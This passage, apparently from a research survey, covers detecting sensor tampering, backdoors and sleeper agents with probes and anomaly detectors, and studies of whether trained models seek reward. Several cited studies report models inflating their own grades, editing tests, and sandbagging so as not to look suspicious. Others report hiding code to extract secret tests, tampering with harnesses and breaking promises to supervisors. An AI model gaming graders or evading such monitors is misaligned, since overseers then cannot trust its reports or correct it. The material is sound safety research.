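On the diamond test set, a probe that detects tampering can score as well as one that detects the diamond. This is because the test set leaves out real positives in which at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond, including cases where someone has planted a decoy but the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues consider either probe useful, since either can remove an agent's incentive to tamper, but an owner who wants to know where the diamond is needs the probe that detects the diamond.

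Replacing Python's keywords and other common words with random letters barely changed the results, so the small model was probably relying on patterns in the data more than on an understanding of Python. However, the methods did about as well on types of action missing from the training data as on familiar ones.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the evidence probe on two of the datasets and got higher scores. The score rose from 0.95 to 0.985 on the diamonds and from 0.86 to 0.961 on the stories. They suspect the gap comes from small differences in how they trained the underlying predictor, and caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

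Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted labels but confidently disagree about some of the untrusted cases. The aim is to find both the direct translator and the human simulator and then choose between them, rather than rely on training to find the direct translator alone. To discourage pointless disagreements, ACE trains the classifiers to disagree only on the cases where they already disagree most. The user has to specify roughly how common disagreement should be. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives.

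Choosing between the classifiers is easy in this benchmark because tampering only hides failures, so the right classifier is the one that answers "no" when they disagree. ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamonds. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but did worse than the evidence probe. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted cases, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering never leaves conflicting measurements. However, the two classifiers can also satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about something irrelevant.

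### Why several measurements might make the problem easier

Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because tampering has a structure that other hidden facts lack. If an AI tries to hack two cameras and succeeds with only one, their footage conflicts, whereas an honest plan that goes wrong usually gives consistently bad readings. Even one camera may be enough, since the parts of a poorly forged video will not fit together.

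The other part of the argument is that shine, hardness and description normally agree because the diamond causes all three. A successful forger has to make the measurements agree by other means.

A detector can use this structure only if the predictor's computation shares it, meaning that the predictor works out once whether the diamond is there and uses the result for all its forecasts. If the predictor handles complicated plans with an entirely different computation, a detector can't learn from the trusted cases what to look for. Some kinds of tampering may also leave no trace when they fail. If outsiders attack the cameras, signs of tampering are likely both when the AI successfully defends the cameras and when the attack succeeds.

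Two of the datasets lack the first kind of structure. A program with an ordinary bug will often pass some tests and fail others, so conflicting results are not a sign of tampering. The evidence probe's poor performance on function correctness is therefore only weak evidence against the idea, although Roger and colleagues are unsure how much of the failure is due to the dataset.

Stronger evidence of a weakness comes from a variant of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor's measurements will conflict and whether the auditor will find signs of tampering. The evidence probe stopped working on this variant, probably because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something instead of whether someone had tampered, which is the human simulator's mistake in a real network. The variant is artificial, but a capable predictor could well represent what its overseers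 will notice even when the text doesn't state it. Training a whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the measurement predictor, worked much better, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95.

### Good readings with an unusual cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) generalized the idea of a common cause in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Under this proposal, engineers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. When the predictor forecasts that a diamond will also appear under a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

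Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for input $x$, and let $\mathbb E[f]$ be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, the problem is to find how much of

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb E[f]$$

comes from the causes that normally make $f$ vary, and how much from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary-looking input.

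Suppose the normal explanation is that the diamond's atoms stay in place and reflect light into the camera in the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, this explanation no longer applies, even though the image is unchanged. In ARC's view, even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly, because the image would then depend on the thief's skill rather than on the original diamond staying in place. The anomaly could be detected only if the predictor represented the swap.

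The approach might avoid ontology identification, because nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or translate it into human terms. But it needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which ARC did not have. ARC also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a large model's behaviour would be impossible.

Even with an explanation, a detector needs a way to tell which changes are important, because a new kind of lock also changes the reason why the diamond is still on its pedestal. Flagging every new cause would rule out the unfamiliar but legitimate plans that make the vault useful, while tolerating too much novelty would let through a picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera. An alarm is also of limited use if people cannot work out what is happening in the flagged case.

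### Models with planted behaviour

ARC suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model is trained to produce when its input contains a trigger. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily check a detector's results.

In a related design, the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a fixed but unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. It then fitted a detector on only easy Alice questions and tested whether the detector could recognise Bob's way of answering on hard ones. In the 2023 experiments the detector worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But as EleutherAI later pointed out, a detector could succeed just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

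Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. This made detection no easier on any task but one, and often much harder. Many of the detectors compare the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, with those from trusted cases. If these have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $a$ is

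$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

It counts a deviation as large if it goes in a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table gives the best average scores. An *online* detector uses only the trusted cases and evaluates each new case as it arrives, while an *offline* detector can also use the whole unlabelled test set.

| Model | Best online average | Best offline average |
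|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.791 |

The vault's owner needs an online detector to prevent the first theft. An offline detector would help only if the owner could tolerate some thefts while evidence accumulated.

Detection scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect. When Llama answered questions about the populations of cities, the average detector scored 0.494, no better than guessing, although the model had learned both ways of answering. Adding more detectors may not help much, because those that used activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Combining them with a different type of detector, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, did not improve results either.

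Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations at all. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters and watch how its loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on many aeroplane images together. An image that it labels "aeroplane" because of a planted checkerboard pattern will respond differently. The score of an input $x$ is the average correlation

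$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples, $w$ ranges over the altered parameters, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat y$ is the original network's own answer to $x$. A low score signals an anomaly. Because the formula uses the network's answer, it needs no correct label for $x$.

Keenan and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to respond with a hostile phrase when a trigger was present. They obtained the following AUROC scores.

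| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Correlation with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the best results so far for the idea that a different internal cause is detectable. The second row is the most relevant to the vault because the model has to infer the trigger from context. But a planted backdoor is a separate mechanism by design, whereas a predictor might use largely the same mechanism to forecast a real diamond and a picture of one. The evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary, and in some of it the method also flags images of a kind the classifier was not trained on. It could likewise flag honest plans merely because they are unfamiliar.

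Another obstacle is that the trusted set must consist of examples where people trust the network's processing as well as its answers. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of these examples containing the trigger rose to 5%, so the set can contain a few mistakes.

### What a probe responds to

Probes can detect planted behaviour in a model very accurately even when they are built without information about the trigger. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models trained to write vulnerable code or insult the user under certain conditions. Probes built from generic pairs of text, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, scored above 0.99. The researchers' explanation is that these models have a very prominent and simple internal representation of whether they are about to misbehave.

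That may be because the misbehaviour was planted. Johnston and colleagues built a probe of the same general type from misconceptions and correct statements, and it scored only 0.642 on Mistral. Their models followed faulty rules but had not been trained to misbehave deliberately, so a probe built from a generic contrast may have had less to detect.

A probe can also succeed by using clues in the text that a person could have read. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The input often contains evidence of such behaviour, for instance in the instructions or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The scores after filtering therefore better indicate how well probes can detect latent knowledge.

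Similarly, Sachin Kumar (2026) reports that probes for deception in Google's Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but collapse when the data change. A reporter trained only on plans that people can follow would necessarily face such a change when applied to plans they can't follow.

The researchers in these experiments planted the behaviour or had some other way to label it, so they could tell when a detector failed. Roger and colleagues show how an owner might set a detection threshold without labels. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the positive cases on the diamond dataset, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and chose a threshold meant to let 5% of fakes through. The evidence probe actually let 3.8% through. But a planner that considered 1,000 plans that fake every measurement would still find about 38 that pass, and could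 choose any of them. The datasets were also fixed, so no agent could learn which kinds of tampering the probe misses.

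## Whether trained models pursue the reward signal

The path test for instrumental goals and most of the remedies based on it describe an agent that maximises a stated objective. Training a network with a reward does not necessarily produce such an agent.

Alexander Turner made this objection in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In most reinforcement learning algorithms, reward adjusts the network by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If the vault's agent earns reward by locking a door when it detects a thief, training strengthens the link from detecting a thief to locking a door. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone choose actions for the sake of it. An agent that had learned to aim at keeping thieves out would have a reason not to hang the picture, since reward for hanging it would change the agent's aims.

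Networks sometimes learn something other than what earned the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. They accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. But they expect long training to favour models that work out which outputs the automated grader will score highly, because this strategy earns high reward under almost any reward function.

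Tampering doesn't require an aim at reward either. If a trained agent hangs a picture in front of the camera, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *Reinforced tampering*: the agent hung pictures during training, and reward strengthened the habit.
- *A general aim at reward*: the agent does whatever it expects to earn reward, and expects the picture to earn some.
- *Planned tampering*: the agent used a model of the world to predict that the picture would lead to a high score, perhaps without ever having tried it.

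Habit, a general aim at reward, and planning can occur together, but they have different consequences. A habit should appear mainly in situations like those in training. An agent with a general aim at reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. A planner can tamper in a new way at the first opportunity.

### The same feedback, different results

Most earlier work on tampering incentives assumed that the agent picks the action with the highest utility under a known function. Uesato and colleagues asked how to tell which function, if any, a learning algorithm optimises, and found that knowing the feedback function isn't enough to answer this.

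In their example, pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating, but the true approval is 1 for useful work and 0 for pressing the button. They ran three versions of Q-learning 100 times each, with the same supervisor approval in all three. With decoupled feedback and a correction for asking about some actions more often than others, the agent favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs. With decoupled feedback but no correction, it did so in 15% of runs, and with coupled feedback in none.

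The 15% is surprising because the agent chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes. But both choices depend on its current policy, which changes during training. Suppose the agent spends half its training pressing the button 90% of the time and the other half pressing it 10% of the time, and asks about the button at the same rates. The average ratings are then as follows.

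| Action asked about | While pressing 90% of the time | While pressing 10% of the time | Average over all questions | Average with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Button | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

Work scores one point higher in each half. But the agent asks about the button mostly while the ratings are inflated and about work mostly while they are not, so the button looks better overall. Asking about the button does not cause the inflation, so a path test on the question would find no incentive to tamper, yet the algorithm can still learn to press the button. The result also depends on the initial values. When they made pressing unlikely, the uncorrected version often learned to work.

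Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found an even larger gap between what a reward favours and what an agent learns. In a small gridworld, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns up to 1 for succeeding, and more reward for relieving three artificial needs, which grow over time. It relieves them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. If $h_k$ is the size of need $k$ and $D=\sum_k h_k^2$, the extra reward at step $t$ is

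$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

When we add up these rewards over an episode, everything cancels except $D_0-D_T$. Each need starts at 0.5, so $D_0 = 0.75$, and the agent can't earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. This is observation tampering, because it changes the reward function's input rather than the function itself. Agents without the action solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it in 2 of 80. In a second task, agents without the action succeeded in all 20 runs, and agents with it in none of 20.

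An agent that maximised this reward would have solved the task. An episode that doesn't solve it is worth at most 0.75, and Metoyer found a successful plan worth at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best of these plans used the reset once or twice on the way to the goal. On a simplified grid, tampering raised the best plan's value by only 0.01 to 0.05. An incentive analysis would therefore have correctly found a motive to tamper, but would also have predicted that the agent would solve the task.

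The trained agents earned only about 0.7. Their choices remained close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would, so they had not simply learned to press it. Metoyer concludes that the training algorithm failed to learn the task. In the setting where he tested a penalty for pressing, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

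### Tampering that training reinforces

Training can reinforce an action only if the agent tries it and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar rule had stopped working. When the right action was rare, the model in each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action won, and a run with about 35 such groups had even odds of success.

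They did not study tampering, but tampering that rarely succeeds should face the same obstacle. If a model tampers successfully once in 10,000 attempts and training samples its attempts in groups of 16, it would need about 350,000 attempts to produce 35 groups that contain a success. This may help explain why, in Anthropic's experiment, the model with no practice at cheating never rewrote its reward code in 100,000 trials.

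Some tampering is much easier to discover. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions under three conditions. In the first, the model graded its own answers, and the grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded its answers, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the third, it gave no grade.

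When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The model that gave no grade had an accuracy of about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 on average. The gap was still 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, so ordinary overconfidence accounted for much of the inflation. On sentiment classification, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward.

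Africa and Ting also proved that an optimal agent would tamper under similar conditions. Suppose a tampering action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r<1$ per step. If later rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step, tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. One honest step followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by $1-r$.

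The results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the models aimed at reward. The models were overconfident before training, so high grades were already common and training could reinforce them. A model that had merely learned to write high grades would behave the same way. Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic also stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral kept an ability it already had.

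Selection can also preserve tampering without adjusting a network. A self-improving agent repeatedly rewrites its own harness, the software that runs a language model. The system tests each version, records the results and chooses which version to keep. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit published runs of four such systems and one automated research system. The auditor flagged improper changes in all five, with rates ranging from 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations. In the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents still contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged changes, some from the first ten iterations.

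These rates are rough. In tests, the auditor found 74.9% of planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, although ordinary edits may cause fewer because the test edits were designed to resemble tampering. Wang and colleagues define harness tampering broadly, to include faulty records and missing components as well as false scores. They label changes by what they did, so the labels don't show why the agent made them. Some flagged changes may have survived because they raised the measured score, and others because they came with a real improvement.

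### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic memos, news articles and other documents claiming, for example, that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

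Let $R(G_f,U_{\neg f})$ be how often the first copy writes in style $f$, when the documents say that the grader wants $f$ and users want the alternative. The measure of reward seeking is

$$R(G_f,U_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},U_f).$$

A positive difference means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents must mention both preferences because, in early tests, models that learned only one party's preference often attributed it to the others as well. A model that wrote in the grader's preferred style could then have been trying to please users.

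The researchers first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed much less.

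Another test used honesty instead of coding style. One version of the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

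| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late model broke its promise less often than the early one did. The effect of beliefs about the grader on promise-breaking grew from 16 percentage points in the early model to 78 in the late one. Neither a general decline in honesty nor a fixed habit of breaking promises would produce this pattern.

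Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short programming tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them can't easily explain why the models also changed their coding style. This is the best evidence so far that reinforced tampering can lead models to pursue reward more generally.

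The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The evidence that reward seeking grows during training also comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training many times to get reliable results. They warn that a null result in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor.

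According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easy to exploit and those that are not. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The grader representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, but such a representation could also help a model that was trying to do the task well.

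### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. Let $p_i$ be the probability of response $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $A_i$ be the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an update multiplies each $p_i$ by $1+\eta A_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average frequency of the trait then changes by

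$$\Delta\bar z=\eta\sum_i p_iA_iz_i=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,A).$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the idea on a simple policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. If no response shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

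Training in many environments reinforces a general strategy more often than a trick that works in only one of them. In a hypothetical example, a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use a trick specific to its environment as to use the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. Each training step in which a strategy can succeed raises its weight by 1%. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, both weights have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 1,000 steps are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, the weight of each trick grows by a factor of only 2.7, while that of the general strategy grows by a factor of about 21,000. The general strategy is then almost eight times as likely as each trick.

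Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can test arguments about these pressures quantitatively. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely. In this model, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant after training, even if it is very rare at first.

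Variety in training environments favours both reward seeking and doing what the user intends, because both strategies work across environments. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine which one training will produce. Reward seeking has an advantage where graders reward something unintended, but loses it where the model wrongly guesses what the grader rewards.

### Planned tampering and the scope of the theorems

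Recent models sometimes tamper in ways that look planned. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Both tricks depend on predicting what will happen later. But these models had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so earlier rewards for similar tricks may have contributed to this behaviour.

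Some of the theorems don't depend on why an agent tampers. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward covers every policy, whether it comes from habit or planning. The guarantee for decoupled approval concerns the average update to a policy, so it describes how training reinforces tampering without assuming that the agent has a goal.

The results from influence diagrams, current-reward-function optimisation and belief-based reward assume an agent that maximises a stated objective. They apply to planned tampering when the planner's objective is known. They apply to a model that aims at reward in general only to the extent that it pursues reward competently, and Metoyer's agents show how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one.

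The remedies also work only if the designer can set the objective. In a planner, engineers can replace the future reward function with the current one by changing a line of code. They can't do this in a network whose aims emerged from training, because they control its reward and its data but not what it learns to pursue.

The vault's planner, by contrast, is built to search for plans whose forecast footage will be rated highly. The predictor may have no aims, or aims unrelated to reward, but if its forecasts are accurate, the planner will still select the picture over guarding the diamond. Turner's objection therefore applies to the vault only if the owner replaces the search with a trained network that proposes plans. The network's proposals would then depend on what its training had reinforced.
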